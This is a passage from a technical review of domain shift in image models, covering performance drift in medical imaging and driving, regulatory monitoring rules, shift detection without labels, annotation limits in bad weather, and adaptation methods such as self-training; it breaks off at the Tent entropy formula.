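A model's performance can also change from year to year at one institution. In *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification in a Veterans Healthcare Administration*, Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025) tested a network trained on chest X-rays of inpatients at a Boston hospital, taken from 2011 to 2016. They used it to detect 14 findings in 259,361 X-rays of outpatients at Boston's Veterans Health Administration, taken from 2010 to 2022.

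Surprisingly, only two findings had a significantly lower AUC on the veterans' images than on held-out images from the first hospital. The AUC fell from 0.727 to 0.519 for a widened central chest and from 0.876 to 0.793 for support devices, such as tubes. It was slightly higher for four findings. But the held-out images came from only 293 patients, so the comparison could easily have missed moderate losses. For example, the drop in AUC for fractures from 0.714 to 0.619 was not significant.

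The year of the examination mattered most. For 12 of the 14 findings, the AUC fell in 2020–2022. The patient's sex made little difference, even though 93% of the veterans were men. The AUC was also mostly stable across age groups.

Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the decline may be due to the training data's increasing age and to the pandemic. COVID-19 may have changed both who came for an X-ray and what the X-rays showed, but the study did not include a COVID-19 label.

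A third possibility is that annotation shift, a change in how the images were labelled, caused part of the apparent loss of accuracy. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, so new habits in writing reports could lower the AUC even if the network classified the images equally well. When the researchers replaced one labelling program, CheXpert, with another, CheXbert, the AUC for an enlarged heart rose from 0.753 to 0.862 on the same X-rays, and the number of studies labelled as showing a widened central chest fell from 33,970 to 7,466.

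Models in other fields often get worse over time too. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review, cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found this decline in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. The review warns against reading that figure as the share of pathology tools that will get worse.

### Why incident reports reveal so little

Public reporting is too thin to estimate how often domain mismatch harms patients. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) finds no estimate of injuries from medical AI relative to how much it is used. It cites an analysis of 266 adverse-event reports about machine-learning devices, in which 16% of the reports described actual harm and 4% described near misses. It also cites a 2026 study in which 43 of 903 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or 4.8%, had been recalled. These figures cover faults of every kind. To calculate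 a rate for domain mismatch, researchers would need to know how many images each device had analysed, how many it got wrong, and why.

The FDA's adverse-event database, MAUDE, was designed for medical devices in general, and *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well it captures problems specific to AI. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sorted its reports into 27 broad categories of device problem. One category covers software, so a program that crashes and a network that misreads images from a new scanner can be counted together.

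Many errors go unreported because no single case looks unusual. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer, and a new scanner lowers the network's sensitivity from 80% to 70%. The network then misses 24 cancers instead of 16. Some of the eight extra women may not learn that they have cancer until years later. Nothing distinguishes their cases from the 16 that the network would have missed anyway, so only a count across all the patients would reveal the change.

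Hospitals seldom keep such a count. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring as largely manual, reactive and improvised, relying on informal feedback and occasional audits. Even large institutions are still developing their methods. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own imaging algorithms into use since 2019 but has only recently paid more attention to monitoring them.

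Monitoring is even harder if a model works without a radiologist, because there is no second reading to compare with the model's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists should read a random sample of the X-rays the software has labelled normal. If the software is wrong about one in 200 of these, a sample of 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one error, though the radiologists would still have to recognise it.

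### Rules for updating and monitoring

A manufacturer that discovers a mismatch may want to adjust its model, but changing a medical device can require new approval from the regulator. The FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application, then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. The agency's current, final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

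Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the three parts of a plan describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their likely effects. A plan for a mammography network might allow a new threshold for each make of scanner, specify how many local images the company must test, and set the lowest acceptable sensitivity. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling and explains which changes still need a new submission. A correction that updates itself every week, as in the simulations by Roschewitz and colleagues, would probably need to be in the plan from the start.

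These plans are voluntary, and they cover changes to the AI, not to the scanner that supplies its images. US rules also require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but drift may not cause any identifiable event of these kinds. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor an AI device's performance in use, and in September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure that performance. Neither document requires anyone to look for drift.

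European law places a broader duty on manufacturers. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, they must follow a written plan to actively collect data on a device's performance throughout its life. They generally have 15 days to report a serious incident. They must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents that could change the balance of a device's benefits and risks. This last rule suits drift better than single-case reporting does, because drift shows up in totals, but it works only if someone is counting the errors. The EU's AI Act will add a monitoring duty for high-risk systems, which include much diagnostic software. Much like the American plans, it will also let manufacturers make changes described in their original assessment without a new one.

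Most of these duties fall on the manufacturer, but the hospital decides when to replace a scanner or change a stain. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises departments to assess the effect of every such change and, if necessary, validate the model again before switching it back on. It also recommends deciding in advance how large a drop in performance should trigger an investigation or shutdown, and keeping a way to return to the previous version.

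## How is a mismatch measured, and how can it be noticed without labels?

The most direct way to measure a mismatch is to run a model on labelled images from both domains and compare its scores. But labels for new images are often expensive or arrive late, so hospitals and car companies also try to detect problems from the images and the model's outputs alone. These methods can detect a change, but they are much less reliable at showing whether it does harm.

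### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The table below, from *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, gives Dice scores for networks that outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in ultrasound images. Each row is a network, and each column is a set of test images. Consensus has no row because it contains only test images.

| Trained on | Unity | Consensus | CAMUS | EchoNet-Dynamic | EchoNet-Pediatric | HMC-QU |
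|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | 0.923 | 0.933 | 0.812 | 0.833 | 0.780 | 0.909 |
| CAMUS | 0.612 | 0.607 | 0.935 | 0.514 | 0.659 | 0.696 |
| EchoNet-Dynamic | 0.828 | 0.872 | 0.789 | 0.931 | 0.867 | 0.852 |
| EchoNet-Pediatric | 0.749 | 0.773 | 0.771 | 0.876 | 0.895 | 0.828 |
| HMC-QU | 0.807 | 0.801 | 0.631 | 0.777 | 0.763 | 0.926 |
| All five together | 0.920 | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.930 | 0.897 | 0.904 |

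Scores along a row come from the same network, but some test sets are harder than others. The Unity network scored 0.923 on Unity and 0.780 on EchoNet-Pediatric, a drop of 0.143. But the network trained on EchoNet-Pediatric scored only 0.895 there. Comparing these two networks down the EchoNet-Pediatric column gives a loss of 0.115 from training on the wrong dataset. Column comparisons are also imperfect, because the training sets differ greatly in size, from 288 images in HMC-QU to 14,930 in EchoNet-Dynamic.

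A loss can look small or large depending on how researchers express it. On CAMUS, the Unity network scored 0.812 and the CAMUS network 0.935. The absolute loss is 0.123 and the relative loss is 13%, but the Unity network's shortfall from a perfect score is nearly three times as large, at 0.188 compared with 0.065. Relative losses can also make a weak model look less robust than a strong one. In the night test by Mahin and colleagues, DETR lost 63% of its clear-day score and YOLO11m lost 53%. But DETR's clear-day score was much lower, so its absolute loss was about 0.18, compared with 0.36 for YOLO11m.

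An average can also hide a large loss of accuracy in a small group. If a classifier is right for 95% of 900 adults but only 60% of 100 children, its overall accuracy is still 91.5%. Separate results for each class or patient group would reveal the problem, although the 60% figure, based on 100 children, has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Differences in file preparation also affect these tables. In the echocardiography study, cropping each image to the fan-shaped area that the ultrasound beam covers and resizing it without stretching raised the HMC-QU network's score on EchoNet-Dynamic from 0.296 to 0.777. Most of that apparent mismatch had therefore come from borders and framing, not from differences in hearts or scanners.

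The manufacturer mattered much less within a single dataset. On Unity's GE images, a network trained on Unity's Philips images scored 0.893, while one trained on Unity's GE images scored 0.911. On the Philips images, the GE network scored 0.894 and the Philips network 0.922. Both drops are far smaller than most of the drops between datasets, although there were only 16 GE test images.

### Recording the same thing twice

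Two datasets usually differ in several ways at once. A paired design changes one condition and keeps the rest as similar as possible, for example by recording the same street in two kinds of weather, scanning the same slide on two machines, or imaging the same volunteers on several MRI scanners. Subtracting one score from the other in each pair removes the effect of anything the two recordings or scans share, such as an unusually difficult street.

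Pairing also requires far fewer images. Suppose Dice scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 between patients, but the difference between two scans of the same patient has a standard deviation of 0.05. To estimate the average drop in Dice to within about 0.02, researchers would need 450 patients per scanner if they scanned different people on each, but only 25 patients in total if they scanned everyone on both.

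Two recordings of the same road can't match exactly because traffic moves and the sun changes position. Sakaridis and colleagues drove each ACDC route again in clear weather and used GPS to match the two recordings frame by frame. But they mounted the camera behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, and in front of it in clear weather and at night. The difference between a rainy image and its clear-weather match therefore includes the effect of the glass.

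Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025), in *How Hard is Snow?*, paired snowy and clear lidar recordings for 3D object detection. Their dataset, CADC+, has 74 pairs of drives from the same season, on similar roads and with the same type of vehicle. Other researchers have used software to remove the snow from snowy scans, but Tang and colleagues object that the cleaned scans often look unrealistic and introduce another mismatch. Mahin and colleagues took their clear-weather baseline from a different dataset, so their comparison was not paired.

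Volunteers scanned on several MRI machines lie in a slightly different position in each. Because most are healthy, their scans can show how much a machine changes a measured brain volume, but not how many tumours a model would miss. Scanning one slide on several machines, as in the sarcoma study, gives a closer match because the tissue and stain stay the same. Computing two images from the same raw CT data, as Soliman did to test reconstruction kernels, gives the closest match because the patient can't move between the two.

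### Changing the weather by degrees

In a simulator, researchers can also vary how severe a condition is. For *SHIFT*, Sun, Segu and colleagues used CARLA to produce 2.5 million labelled frames with different amounts of cloud, rain and fog, different times of day, and different densities of traffic and pedestrians. Conditions stay constant in 4,250 sequences and change during the drive in another 600, for example from day to night. Among the constant sequences, every combination of conditions is equally common, so night scenes are no more likely than day scenes to be rainy or crowded. However, each of these sequences starts from a random position, so they are not exact pairs that differ only in their conditions.

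The table gives results for three networks trained only on clear daytime images.

| Task and score | Clear day | Overcast | Fog | Rain | Dawn or dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, mIoU (%) | 83.6 | 79.4 | 62.4 | 54.6 | 60.8 | 42.8 |
| Object detection, mAP (%) | 46.9 | 41.1 | 21.0 | 41.3 | 37.3 | 15.4 |
| Distance from one camera, error (lower is better) | 9.6 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 19.7 | 27.9 |

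Night lowered scores the most in all three tasks. Fog cut the detection score by 55% and the segmentation score by 25%, while rain cut them by 12% and 35%. This is probably because fog hides small, distant objects, which count as much as near ones in a detection score, whereas rain changes how roads and other large surfaces look. A ranking of weather conditions for one task may therefore be wrong for another.

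Sun and colleagues found a similar trend on real images from BDD100K, which makes the simulation more credible. But the exact losses depend on the thickness of the simulated fog, and severity levels are hard to compare between studies. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that two programs can apply different amounts of blur at the same nominal severity level on a scale of 1 to 5. The same is true of noise, compression and colour changes.

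A weather experiment may have to control more than one property of the weather. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested drone detectors on 91 video sequences at eleven levels of artificial fog, with the same scenes and labels at every level. The detectors were also sensitive to the brightness chosen for the fog (A in the fog equation), so a curve of accuracy against fog density holds only for the brightness used in the test.

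### New times, places, devices and people

In external validation, researchers test an unchanged model on data from outside its training set. That data may come from a later period, another place, a different device or different people.

Testing on later images from the same hospital shows whether a model's accuracy declines over time, as it did for most findings in the veterans' chest X-rays. Testing at another hospital is closer to what happens when a company sells the model, but the scanners, patients and labelling habits all change together, so the cause of any drop in accuracy is uncertain. Comparing two machines is most informative within one hospital, where both scan similar patients. To test a new population, researchers should keep the equipment and labelling rules the same, which was not possible in the comparison of adults' and children's X-rays.

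Many medical models have not passed any of these tests. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* (Oladele, Alimi and Olugbara, 2026) notes that networks with about 99% accuracy on a popular set of retinal scans had not been validated on other datasets. It describes screening for diabetic retinopathy as the closest to clinical use, but the use of one model across different devices as still at the research stage.

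The preprint *Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* (2026) claims that the details papers usually report, such as training set size and network type, cannot predict how much accuracy a model will lose in external validation. The evidence is weak because the preprint's search found exactly 100 records and all of them met the inclusion criteria, which would be very unusual for a real literature search.

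### When accuracy doesn't fall at new sites

A model can also pass an external test because information about the test site leaked into its development. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* (Ubaida, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined software for detecting autism from brain connectivity, which is how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together during an MRI scan. The software had a reported balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.999.

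Most of that score came from two questionnaire datasets in which the sum of the answers determines the label exactly. Without them, balanced accuracy was 0.637. The developers had also used results from the held-out site to choose which version of the network to keep. Ubaida and colleagues found five leaks in total, and with all of them closed, their best system scored 0.632.

They then held out each of 17 sites in turn and trained on the other 16. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, had an AUC of 0.679. In a stricter test, they held out three of the four largest sites, with 359 of the 871 participants, and trained on the other 14. The support vector machine's AUC on those three sites was 0.738, so performance did not fall.

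This is weak evidence that a change of site is harmless, because the 0.679 also came from unseen sites and the comparison therefore includes no test on familiar ones. The three sites were also easier than average. When the researchers held out each one alone, the AUCs were 0.754, 0.716 and 0.797, with an average of 0.749 weighted by site size. The 0.738 is slightly lower than that, although an average of separate AUCs is not strictly comparable with one AUC for all three sites.

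All 17 sites also contributed to the same data release, ABIDE-I. Ubaida and colleagues cite a blind competition on detecting autism from brain scans, in which the best entries had an AUC of about 0.80 on the private test set and 0.72 at a site the organisers added later.

Many multi-site studies standardise each site's measurements using that site's own unlabelled scans, including those from the test site. For a system that combined brain scans with data such as age and sex, this raised the AUC from 0.682 to 0.706. Using test-site scans is reasonable if a new hospital can supply a batch before the model goes into use. But the result then measures performance with domain adaptation, and the model may do worse on a hospital's first patient, before such a batch is available.

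### A bound on the target error

A theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), describes when a model will work in a new domain. It applies to models that choose between two classes. For any model h in a given family, such as all networks with the same layers,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the family can achieve. The divergence d measures how much the disagreement between two models can change from source to target. Any two models in the family disagree on some share of the source images and some share of the target images, and ½d is the largest gap between these shares over all pairs of models.

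The proof takes three steps. Call the model that achieves λ the ideal model.

1. On target images, h can be wrong only where the ideal model is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. Their rate of disagreement on target images is at most ½d higher than on source images.
3. On source images, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the ideal model's errors in the two domains. If the source error is 0.05, ½d is 0.10 and λ is 0.04, the target error is at most 0.19, or 19%.

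Similar images are therefore not enough. If one driving dataset labels pickups as cars and another labels them as trucks, no model can label pickups correctly in both, so λ is large even if the images are identical. Measuring λ requires labels from the target domain, so a company without them has to assume λ is small.

Calculating d exactly is impractical for a large network. Researchers instead train a classifier to tell source images from target images and measure its error rate ε on new images, half from each domain. The proxy distance is

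2(1 − 2ε)

A classifier that only guesses has an error of 50%, which gives a distance of 0. A perfect one gives 2, and one with a 5% error gives 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8. Using 1.8 as d would add 0.9 to the bound, putting the limit on target error above 90%, which is too loose to help decide whether to use a model.

### Why distance is not damage

A classifier may separate two domains by a feature that the diagnostic model does not use. If one hospital prints its logo in the corner of every image, the proxy distance is 2, but a diagnostic model that does not use the corner loses no accuracy because of the logo.

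In the echocardiography study, large differences between datasets did little harm to performance. A simple classifier identified which of the six datasets an image came from with a score of up to 0.97, where 1 is perfect, but the Unity network scored 0.909 on HMC-QU, only 0.017 below the network trained on HMC-QU. In the blood-cell study, how easily a classifier could identify the scanner also did not explain which networks handled a new scanner best.

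A smaller difference between datasets can lead to a larger drop in score. In a plot of image features, EchoNet-Dynamic and EchoNet-Pediatric formed neighbouring clusters, while images from HMC-QU were scattered. But on EchoNet-Dynamic, the network trained on EchoNet-Pediatric scored 0.055 lower than the one trained on EchoNet-Dynamic itself, about three times the Unity network's drop on HMC-QU.

The proxy distance also can't explain why the loss in performance often depends on which of two datasets a network was trained on, because the distance is the same either way. The network trained on CAMUS scored 0.514 on EchoNet-Dynamic, while the one trained on EchoNet-Dynamic scored 0.789 on CAMUS. Both scored about 0.93 on their own datasets.

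Image features can still give a useful warning. In the same study, features such as texture, framing and distance from the training images were used to predict how much Dice would fall on each new image. The predictions explained 61% of the variation in this drop for pairs of datasets left out of the fitting. They did equally well for a new target dataset, but explained only 48% for networks trained on a new source dataset. The most useful feature was how closely an image resembled its nearest neighbours in the training data, and the position of the ventricle in the image also mattered.

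These predictions could probably identify a disastrous transfer, such as most of those from CAMUS, but not rank moderate ones. For unseen pairs, the average error was 0.08, about as large as the EchoNet-Dynamic network's average loss of 0.09 on the other five datasets. Some features require an outline of the ventricle, which a new hospital might not have. Without those features, the share explained fell from 61% to 50%. The study's thousands of images came from only 25 combinations of training and test dataset, so the predictions' accuracy on a seventh dataset is quite uncertain.

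### Testing whether new images have changed

A hospital can monitor a model without labels by keeping a reference set of images from the period when it validated the model and comparing each new batch with that set. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes using statistical tests for this comparison. A two-sample test calculates how often a difference at least this large would arise by chance if both sets came from the same distribution.

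The test may compare simple measurements such as brightness, the features inside a network, or the model's outputs. Outputs are easier to compare because there are fewer of them, and they ignore changes that have no effect on the model. For features, a common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are reference images, y and y′ are new images, and k is a similarity score between 0 and 1. If the two sets are alike, images from different sets are about as similar as images from the same set, so the result is close to zero. Software shuffles the images between the two sets many times and recalculates the result each time to find out how large a value chance could produce.

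The test can detect smaller changes when it compares more images. With 100 images in each set and the usual 5% significance level, a simple test has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.4 standard deviations in a feature's mean. With 10,000 images in each set, it has the same chance of detecting a shift of 0.04. A clinic that takes 20 scans a day would need five days to collect 100. The test with 10,000 images per set could set off an alarm over a change too small to matter.

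Different tests also need different numbers of images. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), detection rates on satellite and aerial images generally rose with the number of images in each batch. The Cramér–von Mises test had consistently high rates even with the smallest batches, while others needed more. But the same detector could behave differently with another network or kind of shift, so a hospital should measure the detection rate on its own model and images before relying on a published one.

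A weekly test at the 5% level will produce two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Testing 20 independent features every week, each at 5%, gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm each week. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 brings that chance back to about 5%, but makes real changes harder to detect.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) also cites work that uses CUSUM charts to detect drift in a medical model's inputs. A CUSUM chart keeps a running total of small deviations instead of testing each batch separately. Each day, the software adds that day's deviation from normal, minus a fixed allowance, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. If a scanner update raises the daily average by 0.5 units and the allowance is 0.25, the total grows by about 0.25 a day and reaches an alarm limit of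 4 after about 16 days.

### Which kind of shift is it?

An alarm doesn't show what changed or what to do about it. In the mammography example, aligning the scores helps after a change of scanner but can cause missed cancers if the disease has become more common.

One way to separate these cases is to estimate the new prevalence and check whether it explains everything. Take the classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. At a prevalence of 10%, it flags 18% of images. If it now flags 34%, and the disease still looks the same, the new prevalence p satisfies

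0.34 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

so p is 30%. The hospital can then resample its reference set until 30% of the images show the disease, and run the two-sample test again. If the two sets now match, a change in prevalence is enough to explain the alarm. If they still differ, the appearance of the images has probably changed too. The method can fail if a new scanner changes the scores in exactly the way that more disease would.

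*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* presents a framework that distinguishes prevalence shift, covariate shift and a mixture of both. The researchers tested it on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs with five types of real shift, and report that it separated the three cases accurately. That would help a hospital choose a response, but the hospital still wouldn't know how much accuracy the model had lost.

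### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many real shifts do no harm, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, notes that most research on detecting shifts does not assess their effect on performance. One method the review describes, average thresholded confidence, estimates accuracy directly:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled source images. Say it is 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed. Say it is 0.70.
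3. On unlabelled target images, count the share whose confidence exceeds 0.70. If it is 75%, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

A single threshold can be misleading when a disease is rare. If 95% of patients are healthy, the threshold mostly reflects how confident the model is about healthy people, and a collapse in sensitivity may go unnoticed. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces MOVAL, a tool that calibrates confidence separately for each class, so changes in class frequency affect its estimates less. MOVAL is designed mainly for acquisition shift in medical imaging.

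All such estimates assume that confidence falls when accuracy falls, but this assumption can fail when the estimates are most needed. For example, the classifiers in the published MRI tests on fruit were badly calibrated on unfamiliar scans. A confidence-based monitor would overestimate the accuracy of an overconfident model.

Another approach compares several models that all fit the training data. If they agree on the source images but often disagree on the new ones, at least some of them must be wrong there, and the training data can't show whether the one in use is among them. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement in its monitoring method, D3M, to avoid false alarms from harmless shifts. D3M can provably detect a harmful shift from a limited number of samples, but only under certain assumptions about how the data changed. Agreement doesn't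 show that the models are right, because they may all make the same mistake.

No method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled images without some assumption of this kind. If two hospitals had identical images but different rules for what counts as disease, any monitor that uses only images and outputs would give the same estimate for both, although the model's accuracy would differ. Labelling a random sample of recent cases is the safest check. A hospital would need to label about 315 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%.

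### When the annotators can't see either

Labels are less reliable when fog, snow or darkness hides objects from annotators. Suppose a foggy image contains ten cars, but annotators can see and label only eight. If a detector finds all ten, the two unlabeled cars count as false alarms and its precision is 80%, while a weaker detector that finds only the eight visible cars gets a perfect score.

*DinoRADE* (2026) describes a detector that combines radar and camera data, and tests it on the K-Radar dataset. Some of the detector's apparent false alarms were real objects that had no labelled box. The paper also estimates that weather completely blocked the camera in 4,900 of the dataset's 35,000 frames, so people labelling from those images alone would have missed every object.

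Annotators can recover some hidden objects if they have other views of the scene. ACDC's annotators used the paired clear images and the surrounding video, and left out anything still unclear. A clear image helps them label buildings and pavements, but not a pedestrian who was there only on the foggy day. Annotation took an average of 3.3 hours per image.

Few studies have examined how poor visibility affects annotators, according to *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (Humblot-Renaux, 2026). If several people label the same murky image independently, their disagreements show where the labels are uncertain. But objects that all of them miss will still count as background.

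Labels from another sensor can have the opposite fault of marking objects that the camera cannot see. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated dataset, used lidar to create boxes for its camera images and checked 13,319 of them against the simulator's record of which pixels showed vehicles. In 765 boxes, or about 6%, vehicles filled less than a tenth of the area. Some of these boxes marked vehicles that the lidar could detect but an obstacle hid from the camera. Missing them would lower a camera-based detector's score.

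A comparison of two networks on the same images can fairly leave out hidden objects, since neither network could have found them. But a test of whether a car is safe should count them, because the car can still hit a pedestrian its camera could not see.

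## What recovers the lost performance in driving?

The simplest way to recover accuracy lost to bad weather is to train on labelled images of that weather. Because labels are expensive, researchers also simulate weather, train on unlabelled images, start from large pretrained networks, or add sensors.

### Labelled images of the missing conditions

Labelled images from ACDC improved all four segmentation networks that Sakaridis and colleagues trained on them. The table compares each network's mIoU on ACDC's test images after training on clear Cityscapes images and after training on ACDC's 1,600 labelled training images.

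| Network | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on ACDC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2 | 38.0 | 55.3 | 17.3 |
| RefineNet | 43.7 | 65.3 | 21.6 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 41.6 | 70.0 | 28.4 |
| HRNet | 35.3 | 75.0 | 39.7 |

Some of the gain comes from training on images from the same camera and roads as the test images. Xu's experiment stayed within one dataset, so it measures the effect of night labels more cleanly. They added up to 14 points at night.

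The first labeled images help most. Training on 100 ACDC images raised DeepLabv2's score to 47.1, just over half of the full gain. With 200 images it scored 49.3. At 3.3 hours of annotation per image, 100 images take about 330 hours and 1,600 take about 5,300 hours, or roughly three years of work for one person.

Labels from one kind of bad weather also help in another. DeepLabv3+ scored 25.0 at night after training on Cityscapes, 46.0 after training on ACDC's rain images, and 59.2 after training on its night images. The camera probably explains part of the gain from the rain images, but training on night images raised the score by another 13 points.

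A car can use one network for all conditions. HRNet trained on all four conditions scored 2 to 6 points higher in each one than HRNet trained on that condition alone, although the combined training set was also four times as large.

### Adding weather to clear images

Simulated images can reuse the original labels, because a car in a clear image is still in the same place after software adds fog. *UniDA3D* (Wu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) creates foggy, rainy and night versions of nuScenes images for 3D object detection.

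For fog, they applied the equation given earlier, using a pretrained network to estimate the depth of each pixel. They varied the extinction coefficient β between 0.6 and 1.4. If depth were in metres, visibility would be only 2 to 5 m, so the depths are presumably relative, which would mean the fog doesn't correspond to any particular visibility.

The software adds rain by creating random specks, blurring them into streaks 7 to 15 pixels long and blending them into the image. A network called UNIT encodes the daytime image and generates a night image from that encoding.

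Each method leaves out effects that matter on a real road. The simulated fog is uniform, errors in the estimated depth can leave halos around objects, and sharp shadows from a sunny day may remain under the fog. The simulated rain adds streaks but doesn't wet the road or put drops on the lens. A network that generates night images has no information about which lamps would be lit, and it may erase a pedestrian or change a vehicle's shape. Partly for this reason, Wu and colleagues treated their generated images as unlabelled, even though the boxes from the original images were available.

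They report substantial gains over other camera-only detectors, but their benchmark also consists of generated images, so the gains may be smaller in real fog or rain.

Training on simulated fog has had mixed results in real fog. SFSU, a segmentation method trained on Cityscapes images with simulated fog, scored 45.6 on ACDC's fog images, while RefineNet, trained on the ordinary Cityscapes images, scored 46.4. CMAda, which used simulated fog together with real fog images from Zurich, scored 51.2. The three methods may differ in other ways, but simulated fog alone gave no visible benefit. Simulated fog also can't prepare a network for a different camera or different roads.

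Image translation can instead copy the general look of real target images. Fourier domain adaptation (FDA) treats an image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. It takes the strength of the broadest waves from a target image and keeps everything else from the labelled source image, so colour and lighting change but objects stay where they were. FDA raised DeepLabv2's score on ACDC from 38.0 to 45.7, the best result among the eight adaptation methods that Sakaridis and colleagues tested. Six of the eight lowered the score. Using 100 labelled images gave a higher score than FDA, 47.1.

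Lidar simulation adds fog or snow to a scan by changing its recorded points. To add fog, software calculates how much the fog would weaken each return and how strongly the fog near the sensor would reflect the pulse. It deletes a point if the return would be too weak to detect, and moves it closer to the sensor if the fog's reflection would be stronger than the return. To add snow, it places flakes at random in the beams and repeats the calculation.

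Simulated fog and snow are limited by the data the lidar stored. A typical dataset contains one or two peaks for each pulse, not the full record of returning light, so the software has to estimate the rest. The simulations also usually leave out spray from tyres and ice on the sensor's cover.

### Self-training with a slow teacher

A company can collect unlabelled images of bad weather just by driving in it. Self-training uses these images by having a network produce its own labels, as ST3D does for lidar. DAFormer, published in 2022, made the approach much more successful for segmenting street images. It trains two copies of a network, a student and a teacher:

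1. The student learns from a labelled source image, such as a clear street in Cityscapes.
2. The teacher assigns a class to every pixel of an unlabelled target image, such as a snowy street in ACDC.
3. Software counts the share of pixels for which the teacher's confidence exceeds a threshold. This share becomes the weight w of the teacher's labels for that image.
4. Software cuts about half of the classes out of the source image and pastes them onto the target image, along with their correct labels.
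5. The student learns from this mixed image. Pasted pixels count fully and the others count with weight w.
6. The teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's, and the process repeats with new images.

The last step follows

new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student

After about 700 updates, half of the teacher still comes from its earlier parameters, so one bad batch changes the labels very little. Because the car runs only one finished network, self-training adds no computation during driving.

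The weight applies to the whole image. If the teacher is confident about 70% of the pixels, every label counts 0.7, including the doubtful ones. A confident mistake in an otherwise easy image therefore receives nearly full weight. DAFormer scored only 58.4 for roads on ACDC, although DeepLabv2 scored 71.9 without any adaptation. The student may have learned to mislabel roads from the teacher's mistakes.

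Later methods kept the same basic process. HRDA combined close-up and wide views of the scene. MIC hid random patches of the target image, so the student had to predict their class from the surroundings. MIC scored 90.8 on roads. The table shows mIoU on ACDC's test images for methods that trained on labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled ACDC images.

| Method | Year | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| DAFormer | 2022 | 55.4 |
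| HRDA | 2022 | 68.0 |
| MIC | 2023 | 70.4 |
| CoDA | 2024 | 72.6 |
| WA2Net | 2025 | 73.8 |
| Rein-A with DINOv2-Giant | 2025 | 78.4 |
| HeuSCM | 2026 | 72.9 |
| ICM with DINOv3 | 2026 | 75.7 |

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) present HeuSCM in *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions*. A second network monitors training and learns which classes to paste at each stage, instead of following a fixed order from easy to hard.

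Li and colleagues developed ICM to reduce confusion between surfaces that look alike in bad weather. For each type of surface, such as road, ICM copies patches from areas the teacher labels confidently onto areas where the teacher is unsure. The student must still predict the original classes. Adding ICM to MIC with a DINOv3 backbone, the pretrained part of the network that extracts image features, raised the score by 1.3 to 2.0 points, so most of ICM's 5.3-point lead over the original MIC probably came from the newer backbone. Rein-A had scored higher a year earlier, although Li and colleagues call their result the state of the art.

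The best adapted networks now score higher than the 75.0 that HRNet reached with labels in 2021. A network with a modern backbone might score higher still if it also trained on ACDC's labels, so this result doesn't show that labels are unnecessary.

Comparing scores from the same network gives a better idea of what self-training adds. *FRIEREN* (2025) describes a network that scored 81.9 on Cityscapes and 61.9 on ACDC. Self-training on unlabelled ACDC images, with additional guidance from the pretrained model CLIP, raised the ACDC score to 66.1. That recovered about a fifth of the difference, although ACDC may be inherently harder, in which case not all of the difference could be recovered.

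### Adapting while the car drives

Self-training requires images of the target conditions before the car meets them. Test-time adaptation instead updates the network on each new image in use. The best-known method, Tent (2021), tries to make the network's predictions more certain. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p·ln p

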